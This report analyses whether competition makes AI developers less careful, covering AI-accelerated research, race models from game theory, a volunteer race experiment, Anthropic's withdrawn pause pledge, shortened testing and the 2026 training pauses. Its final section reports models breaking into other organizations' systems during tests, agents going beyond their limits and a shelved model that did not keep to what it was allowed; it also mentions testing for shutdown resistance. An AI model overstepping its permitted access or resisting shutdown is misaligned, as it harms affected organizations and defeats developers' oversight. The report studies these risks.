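Researchers disagree about whether these limits will constrain AI progress before 2030. In a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI judged that the industry could probably overcome each bottleneck it examined. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that progress could plausibly slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up research.

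### When AI does the research

If AI can do research, a developer can get more research done by paying to run more copies of a model, without hiring anyone. Anthropic says this is already happening. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026 and led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to judge who was leading the work.

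METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast (1.3 to 3 times) in October 2026 as a year earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is when AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next.) METR didn't think extra compute explained the speed-up. Its best guess was that about 80% came from Anthropic using its own AI for research.

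Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and the estimate covers only abilities that are easy to measure.

Anthropic was more cautious at first. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI research progresses at twice the fastest pace that developers sustained before AI contributed much. In August Anthropic said it didn't believe it had reached that point, but by early November it was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

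Outsiders can't easily see the speed-up because the clearest signs come from models Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from one jump. He reports that, before METR's assessment, Anthropic's estimates had risen from at least 1.5 times the old pace to about 1.7 times.

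Public evidence is less dramatic. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch index in November, when the earlier trend pointed to 168. That is barely within the range Epoch AI expected, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point. Epoch AI also looked at contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which contributors added code that would normally take a very large effort rose from about 2% to 8% in a year. But after giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, Epoch AI concluded that they couldn't yet automate its jobs (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

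People disagree most about what happens when AI researchers have to wait for chips. Suppose half of a research project is thinking and writing code, and the other half is waiting for experiments to run. AI that does the first half ten times faster makes the whole project only 1.8 times faster. Waiting then takes up most of the remaining time, so more compute for experiments becomes more valuable.

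AI might avoid some of the waiting by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four developers to test whether researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. They found that researchers can in one version of their model, but not in another that accounts for how large frontier experiments have become. We can't yet tell from the data how far AI research could accelerate without more chips.

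### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 models that took first place between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

Companies have kept the lead for longer than their individual models, because they often replaced their own leading model with a newer one. In Epoch AI's September data, OpenAI held first place from April 2025 to June 2026, except for 23 days when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. Some changes at the top came from score differences too small to be statistically meaningful. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took first place from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's index and from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

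Epoch AI found that open models trailed the best models by an average of only four months between January and May 2026. This estimate counts an open model as having caught up once it is no longer clearly worse. Requiring a higher score would make the lag six months. The average gap in scores, 8 points, equals about seven months of progress at the recent rate. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't release all their best models. Another Epoch AI analysis found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

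Denain and Wu report that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. When rivals copy a leader's work quickly, part of the leader's research spending also speeds up the rivals' progress.

Quick imitation makes a lead less valuable, but it also gives the developer a reason to keep spending on research. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model better than the free ones earns its developer an extra $3 billion a month. That lead would be worth $180 billion if it lasted five years, but only $21 billion if free models caught up in seven months. With a secure five-year lead, the developer could cut its research budget and still collect the $180 billion. If free models keep catching up, it has to stay ahead of them to keep earning the $3 billion, so it is willing to spend up to that amount every month on better models.

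Epoch AI suggests that a developer could also compete by offering better connections to other software instead of relying on a better model. Customers care about more than test scores. In early December, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that he found GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model, more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, so he mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5.

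Leads could grow longer if AI takes over more of the research. METR's evidence included three internal Anthropic models that were better than any the public had seen. A company can use such a model for its own research before rivals have anything to copy, so public rankings may understate how far ahead the company is.

### If spending stopped growing

AI would keep improving for some time even if spending stayed at its 2026 level. The amount of computing capacity added each year has grown about 2.5-fold annually, while the four biggest companies' capital spending is growing about 1.8-fold in 2026, so each dollar seems to buy roughly 40% more computing than it did the year before. If each dollar kept buying 40% more every year, a flat budget would still increase the world's AI computing power by about 84% in the first year, and growth would then slow toward 40% a year.

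In the long run, the compute used to train frontier models would grow about 1.4-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. If methods kept improving at Ho and colleagues' middle rate, progress would slow to about 7.5 index points a year, a little over half its present pace. If methods improved only as fast as compute for experiments allowed, progress would slow to about 3 points a year.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, reaches a similarly pessimistic result. It measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In the paper's model, this length grows in proportion to compute, because better methods also depend on compute. OpenAI projects that compute will keep growing, but more slowly. Under that projection, the model predicts that AI that can do month-long tasks with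 80% reliability will arrive seven years later than the current trend implies.

In their model, AI research cannot keep accelerating without more compute. If METR is right about Anthropic, flat spending could slow progress much less than the model predicts. But AI systems that do research also need chips, and a developer with a fixed budget would have to take those chips from its customers or its experiments.

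## In theory, when does racing make AI less safe?

A developer can't use the same chips, staff and time both to make an AI system safer and to finish it sooner. In most formal models of an AI race, this tradeoff leads developers to take fewer precautions than they would without rivals, because the reward for finishing first goes to one of them while a disaster hurts them all. The size of this effect varies a lot, and under some conditions it disappears.

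### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster, however careful the losers were.

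A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. A team that loses to a rival whose AI works gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the hostility between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Teams can be hostile in this sense without disliking each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to companies, suggests that a company may prefer a rival's success to a disaster because being first brings little advantage, or because a disaster would damage the wider economy.

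In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, capability mostly determines who wins, and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

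*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, doubling either the number of teams or the hostility between them halves their safety level. The number of teams matters because a team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins. With many rivals, each team is unlikely to win, so it has less reason to be careful.

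The table shows the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The model assumes that an AI built without any precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The comparisons between rows and columns are more useful.

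The teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capabilities. Once they can see each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose hostility is 0.5 and the leader's capability is 0.25 higher than the second team's. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.25, which would give it about a 25% chance of a success worth 1. If it loses, the leader has a 50% chance of succeeding, which is worth 0.5 to the second team. The second team's expected payoff is about 0.25 either way, so it gains nothing by lowering its safety level to win. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

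However, when capability matters little and hostility is low, teams that can see everyone's capability may be safer than teams that know only their own. More teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With *μ* at 5 and hostility at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Here, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

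### Should rivals know how close they are?

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied a similar race between two states in which the weaker one can still win. "Decisiveness" is their term for how much a small lead matters. If two states are evenly matched and one cuts its safety level by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.5% when decisiveness is 1, to 65% when it is 6, and to 88% when it is 20. States gain more from cutting corners when decisiveness is high, so risk usually rises with it.

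Revealing capabilities can raise or lower the risk. If two states learn that one is far ahead, they compete less, because the one behind has little chance of winning and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. But they cut their precautions sharply if they learn they are nearly level. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with hostility at 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher.

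They illustrate this with past technology races. After Sputnik showed in 1957 that the United States was slightly behind the Soviet Union, the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa secretly built a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. But in the missile gap, secrecy fueled the race, because it let the United States overestimate the Soviet Union.

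The history of the atomic bomb fits their argument about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed. The American government then spent heavily, and later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. (His colleagues had calculated that this was very unlikely.)

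These cases illustrate the argument but don't test it, because they aren't a random sample. The satellite race is also an odd example, since a failed launch wouldn't have been a global disaster.

AI developers know a lot about each other's released models but much less about each other's internal ones. Public rankings show that the released models are close in ability, which could encourage developers to cut corners on safety if a small lead is enough to win the race. The rankings do less harm if rivals can still catch up after falling behind.

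Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered what happens if the loser can cause a disaster, for example by running dangerous tests before the race ends. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, because its rival's carelessness can still ruin both of them. When neither state knows its own capability and hostility is 0.9, their formula implies that each takes only 55% of the precautions it would take if only the winner could cause a disaster. Assuming that either state can cause one probably describes AI better, since a developer in second place also trains and tests powerful models.

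### Why firms may race at a loss

Teams in these models choose how carefully to race, but they can't stay out. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also examines whether reaching AGI is worth it for the firms. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed improves the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting them into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

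With more firms in the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. If the industry's total resources stay the same, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose two firms have $50 billion each and put 60% into speed and the rest into safety. If there were instead five firms with $20 billion each, and they put 80% into speed, the industry's safety spending would fall from $40 billion to $20 billion. Each firm's safety budget would fall by a larger proportion, from $20 billion to $4 billion, which matters if firms don't share their safety research.

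New competitors may also bring new resources. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that each keep their own compute as others join. In the cases it calculates, total risk still rises with the number of labs.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race to AGI even though they expect to lose on average. With fewer firms, they can expect to gain from reaching AGI.

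For example, suppose two firms each decide whether to race for a prize of 30. In a catastrophe, each firm loses 100, whether or not it raced. The chance of a catastrophe is 20% if one firm races and 25% if both do. For simplicity, the winner gets the prize even if there is a catastrophe.

If a firm's rival is racing, a firm that joins has an even chance of winning a prize worth 30. Its expected share of the prize is 15 and its expected loss from a catastrophe is 25, so it expects −10 overall. If it stays out, it expects −20, because its rival may still cause a catastrophe. If the rival isn't racing, the firm expects 30 − 20 = 10 from racing and 0 from staying out. Each firm does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and expect −10, although both would get 0 if neither raced.

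As in the investment contest, each firm ignores the harm it does to others. When the second firm joins, it raises the chance of a catastrophe by five percentage points, an expected loss of 5 for each firm. It joins anyway because its expected prize of 15 outweighs its own loss of 5.

If every additional firm adds another five points of risk, the race can attract several more.

| Firms racing | Chance of catastrophe | What each racing firm expects | What one would expect if it dropped out |
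|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | −10 | −20 |
| 3 | 30% | −20 | −25 |
| 4 | 35% | −27.5 | −30 |
| 5 | 40% | −34 | −35 |

A firm expects to gain only if it races alone, but none of the five would be better off quitting the race by itself. Going from five firms to two would cut the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 25%. A lone firm would still take a 20% risk of catastrophe, and its expected gain of 10 is smaller than the expected loss of 20 it imposes on a single bystander.

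The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the model's three creators work, suggests that this reasoning could explain why some AI executives warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. But executives might also say such things to impress customers or to burden smaller competitors with rules.

Tan reaches a similar result by treating AGI as an investment that a firm can make now or later. Under some conditions, which Tan calls the "suicide region", firms deploy AGI as fast as they can despite an expected loss.

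A greater danger can make restraint easier. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in the two-firm illustration is 35% if one firm races and 40% if both do. A firm racing alone then expects 30 − 35 = −5, so it would rather stay out if its rival does. If its rival races, it still does better by joining, with −25 instead of −35. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which each firm holds back if it trusts the other to do the same. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar division when firms can watch each other and respond.

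### Why extra resources can help or hurt

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes a catastrophe less likely when AGI arrives if the number of firms is below a critical number, but more likely if it is above.

One way to understand the reversal is to look at how much a single firm changes the time until AGI arrives. Suppose four firms each have a steady chance of reaching AGI, and each would need 20 years on average if it worked alone. With all four working, the first reaches AGI in five years on average. If one drops out, that average rises by 20 months. If every firm instead had twice the resources and worked twice as fast, the average would be two and a half years, and one firm's departure would add only ten months.

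Below the critical number, firms want AGI to arrive soon because they expect to profit from it. If they have more resources, they will develop it quickly anyway, so putting still more into speed saves less time. This gives them more reason to spend the extra money on making their AI work safely.

Above the critical number, firms expect AGI to hurt them on average, so they would benefit from a delay. But well-funded rivals will reach AGI soon whatever one firm does. A firm that holds back now delays AGI by less than before and still gives up its chance of the prize, so it is more likely to spend the extra money on speed.

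A limit on compute could therefore increase risk in an industry with few firms, because it would leave them less compute for safety, but it could reduce risk in an industry with many. A government can't tell from the model which case it faces, because the critical number of firms depends on how large the prize and the danger are, and people disagree about both.

### Does safety slow developers down?

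All of these models assume that safety precautions slow a developer down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* gives the usual reason, that meeting higher technical standards costs money. Some precautions clearly do cause delays, such as extra months of testing on a finished model.

Other safety work makes a model more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a small model trained with human feedback to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used this training partly to make the model more truthful and less harmful, but the training also made it better at following instructions, which customers wanted. A company would do this kind of work even in a fierce race.

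A race is more likely to crowd out precautions that customers never notice, such as testing whether a model would resist being shut down. If a precaution takes no extra time or money, developers don't have to choose between it and speed. If it still takes some, but less than before, they may respond by taking other risks. In Gan's model, for example, labs race faster when a rule makes all of them do more safety research, which cancels part of the benefit.

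### How much is it worth to be first?

Racing is less attractive if the firm that comes second can copy the winner. In the two-firm illustration, suppose a firm that stays out can copy its rival's AI and take 12 of the prize of 30. If its rival races, it expects 12 − 20 = −8 by staying out, which is better than −10 by joining. A firm that races alone keeps only 18 of the prize and expects −2, so it would rather not race. Once the follower can take more than a third of the prize, both firms do better by staying out.

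Rivals have copied new AI abilities quickly so far, but AGI might be harder to match. Even if it is, the first country or company to reach it might not gain lasting control. *Against racing to AGI* argues that people who recommend racing overestimate what the winner would gain, underestimate the risks, and neglect the alternatives. But if developers believe in a winner-takes-all prize, they will race for it whether or not it exists.

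### What if developers misjudge the danger?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team knows exactly how dangerous it is to skip precautions. Suppose two fully hostile teams don't know their capabilities and *μ* is 2, the case in which the table shows no risk. Both take full precautions because they know an AI built without any would certainly cause a disaster. If they believed such an AI had only a 20% chance of causing one, the same calculation would lead both to take no precautions.

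If they are right about the 20%, the risk of disaster has risen from zero to 20% even though the technology is less dangerous. If they are wrong and the original assumption holds, disaster is certain. A modest danger can therefore do more harm than a severe one that everyone recognizes, and a severe danger that people underestimate does the most harm.

Developers also disagree about the danger. In the earlier race for a prize of 30, suppose one firm thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if one firm races and 15% if both do. It will race whatever its rival does. The other firm puts these chances at 40% and 45%, so it would never race alone. But once the first firm is racing, the second expects −30 from joining and −40 from staying out. It therefore joins a race that it expects to hurt it, because a rival it considers reckless is already racing.

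Mistakes about rivals can have a similar effect. Albert Einstein urged the American government to work on an atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him as later saying that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

### Can safety sell?

Customers might reward careful developers, which would give developers a commercial reason not to cut corners. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of the report, a bonus of more than 1 from customers for being careful would work as well as a penalty for going fast.

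Competition encourages safety most when the customer would suffer from a fault and can check for it. A bank has good reason to pay more for a model that doesn't leak its clients' records, and it can test several models before buying. Banks and hospitals also tend to sign long contracts, so a developer with a bad reputation could lose years of business. A developer with rivals may therefore benefit more from spending on this kind of safety than a monopolist would, since a monopolist's customers have nowhere else to go.

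Buyers can't easily judge whether a developer's next model might escape its control. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that when buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, sellers of good cars may not get a fair price. A careful AI developer has the same problem if every developer claims to be careful. Outside inspectors could help if customers trust them.

But even a customer who could measure the risk of catastrophe would have little reason to pay to reduce it. Suppose a careful developer charges businesses $10,000 a year more than a less careful rival does. A business that pays the extra hardly changes the chance of a worldwide disaster, and everyone else benefits from any reduction as much as it does. Most businesses would rather save the money and hope that others pay. Customer demand therefore does more to prevent faulty products than catastrophes that would hurt everyone.

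### Can a leader afford to be careful?

A developer that is far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with visible capabilities, the leader takes full precautions once its lead is at least as large as the hostility *e*. Suppose full precautions delay an AI system by 12 months. The leader then needs a six-month lead to take full precautions if hostility is 0.5, and a 12-month lead if hostility is 1. With hostility at 0.5 and a lead of only two months, it takes a third of the full precautions.

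The average seven-month gap that Epoch AI found between American and Chinese models would be enough at a hostility of 0.5, but not at 1. It also wouldn't help an American developer whose closest competitor is another American company a few weeks behind. A leader could use its extra time to extend its lead instead of making its AI safer, particularly if it expects the race to continue after AGI. This can't happen in the model, because the race ends when someone wins.

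The follower may not stay careful either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, found that a trailing state that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, usually avoids a risky technology until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work in which a wider gap between leader and follower lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. A follower that can't accept losing may deploy an unsafe AI because it has no other hope of catching up, and the leader's precautions can't prevent that.

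## Has competition made AI companies less careful?

Competition has changed what at least one AI company promises about safety, but it's harder to show that competition has made companies less careful. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development when its safeguards weren't good enough, citing its rivals as a reason. Newspapers have reported that OpenAI cut short some safety tests to keep up with competitors. But both companies stopped some of their training in the summer of 2026, which suggests that speed isn't their only concern.

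Nobody can rerun the AI industry without competition to see whether companies would be more careful. Researchers can instead run small experiments in which volunteers race each other, although these also have problems.

### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between a safe move, which took them 1 step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also earned 1.4 more points than a safe one, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and if the players tied, they split the points.

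A winner who had made unsafe moves could lose all the points from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had moved unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 90% group who had moved unsafely in a third of the rounds therefore had a 30% chance of losing the points. Players who tied faced the same risk, but losers didn't.

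These rules make a little carelessness very tempting. If both players move safely for nine rounds, each gets 59 points. A player who makes one unsafe move against such a rival wins the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of a setback even in the 90% group. That player's expected score is about 99 points.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also predicted that a player's general attitude to risk would affect how often they moved unsafely. Neither prediction held. After seeing the first results they added the 10% group, whose players moved unsafely somewhat more often than the others. (One caption in the paper has this the wrong way round, judging by the paper's own statistics.)

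They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. People were more likely to move unsafely after their rival had done so. In the main analysis, a player who would otherwise have moved unsafely 50% of the time did so about 65% of the time after an unsafe move by the rival. In the type of model they had registered in advance, the figure was only about 57%, and the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

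The evidence about the effect of falling behind is weaker, even though the paper's title refers to it. After both players had moved safely, those who were behind were more likely to switch to an unsafe move. This result is statistically significant in one version of the main analysis but not in another that ignores each player's opening move. For players who had just moved unsafely against a safe rival, the estimated effect of being behind is the opposite.

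Researchers who search their data for patterns after their predictions fail will find some by chance, so a new experiment needs to confirm these results. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that the results show associations, not causes, because each player's moves affect the rival's later ones. Pairing people with a computer that moved at random would avoid this problem. Adding a group that played without a rival would be even more useful, because without that comparison the experiment can't show whether competition itself made anyone less careful.

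The volunteers' situation was also very different from that of companies. The players had no customers, regulators or worried employees. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the main concern about AI is that an accident would hurt people who had no part in the race.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026), a follow-up, used AI models as players. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 chose them 33% of the time. But a model can return a valid move without following the game. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the effect of a move correctly only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory. The results apply to particular models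 given particular instructions, and we can learn almost nothing from them about the people who run AI companies.

### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Company documents are better evidence. In 2023 Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and repeated the pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025). In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund describe this as a commitment to pause.

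Anthropic gave up the commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't promise to follow the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

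Companies rarely name their rivals as the reason for weakening a safety promise. Still, Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and it doesn't claim that a competitor had forced it to release something dangerous before it withdrew the promise. It also gives reasons unrelated to rivals, such as finding fixed lists of safeguards too rigid. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) stressed transparency and accountability. A company that wanted more freedom for commercial reasons would also probably prefer to blame its competitors.

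People disagree about how firm the old pledge was. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. But since 2024, a footnote in the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version as basically giving up on hard commitments, though he thinks dropping a promise openly is more honest than breaking it quietly.

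Anthropic's remaining promises depend partly on its rivals. It promises to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay them until it matches its competitors' precautions, but only if it has strong evidence that all competitors with similar models are being careful. This second condition is hard to meet. If there were five such competitors, each with a 90% chance of being careful independently of the others, the chance that all five were careful would be only 59%.

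Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, the situation in which the theoretical models predict the most corner-cutting. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, says it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. This is a statement of intent that leaves the decision with Anthropic. The question may soon be practical, because Anthropic has told investors it may soon reach the threshold for automated AI research, which is meant to match its definition of a highly capable model.

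Other parts of the new policy are stricter. Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some cases, let outside experts criticize it. So the change weakened Anthropic's commitments more than its overall care.

Competition was decisive if Anthropic would have kept the pledge without close rivals, which earlier drafts of the policy could show. Another test would come if its rivals adopted strong safeguards. If competition was the real reason, Anthropic should then be willing to make a firm promise again.

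OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, which lets it relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change publicly, judge that it won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit how far standards can fall, but OpenAI could meet the last one by being only slightly stricter than the least careful company. If OpenAI announced that it was using the clause, that would be about the clearest proof possible that a rival's actions had led a company to lower its standards. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may have since changed.

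The timing of a change can also raise suspicion. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to. Anthropic says the threats the standard addresses didn't justify protection against such insiders. A company might well notice this only when it first has to apply a standard, but it might also lower the standard to avoid missing a launch date. Internal estimates of how long it would have taken to meet the original requirement would help show which happened here.

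### Less time for tests?

The most direct evidence of haste is an internal Microsoft email from the start of the boom, which the New York Times reported on in April 2023. In it, Sam Schillace, an executive, said it would be a fatal error to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to launch a product often wins in the long run simply because it started first. This is racing in the strict sense, although one executive's email doesn't show how Microsoft made its final decisions.

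OpenAI's safety tests have reportedly become much shorter. The company spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date in May. It launched the model a day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

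In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers didn't find some of its dangerous abilities until two months into testing.

These periods aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-4's six months included work to improve the model, and the later figures cover only particular tests or testers. OpenAI also said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Developers now release models much more often, and a small update to a thoroughly tested model may not need another six months. But an update can also introduce a dangerous ability that the previous version lacked.

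A company that tests less often isn't necessarily being less careful, either. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between its full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

Researchers could test the effect of competition by comparing many releases. If companies shorten their tests when a rival is about to launch, and the models are otherwise similar, competition is the likely cause. Most companies don't publish when each test began and ended, so outsiders currently can't make this comparison well.

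### How much goes to safety?

The best-known figure for safety spending comes from a promise OpenAI made in July 2023. It said it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over the next four years, to a new team working on how to control AI more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that much and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned that month, saying that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team.

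Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the safety team's share would have shrunk quickly. The company's computing power grew 17-fold in the two years to December 2025, so a fifth of the starting amount would have been only about 1.2% of the total by the end.

Staff numbers are also hard to interpret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of AGI had left the company. Some other OpenAI employees also did safety work, and some of those who left may have continued theirs elsewhere.

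Companies can also choose what to count as safety spending, because some safety work improves the product too. A company could double its reported safety budget by relabeling existing work. The breakdown of Anthropic's compute spending between customers and research doesn't show safety research separately, so it can't be used to work out how much the company spends on safety.

Leike's account suggests that OpenAI prioritized other uses of compute over safety research, but even without rivals, it would have had to divide scarce chips between serving customers and safety research. To isolate the effect of rivals, we would need to know whether OpenAI moved chips away from safety because a competitor was catching up.

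### Why companies stopped in 2026

AI companies can still pause some of their work while competing with each other. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Both companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests.

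OpenAI went further in late September, after more cases of its agents going beyond their limits. It said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any work in which they used tools. The Associated Press reported that it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The same month, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was allowed to do. Mark Zuckerberg also said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

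OpenAI's August pause has clearly ended. Anthropic described its own pause as lasting weeks, and released new models in September and November. OpenAI's September pause appears to have ended at least in part, because Mowshowitz was using a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in early December. His use of it doesn't show when training resumed or what safeguards OpenAI had added, and OpenAI may have done much of the model's training before the pause.

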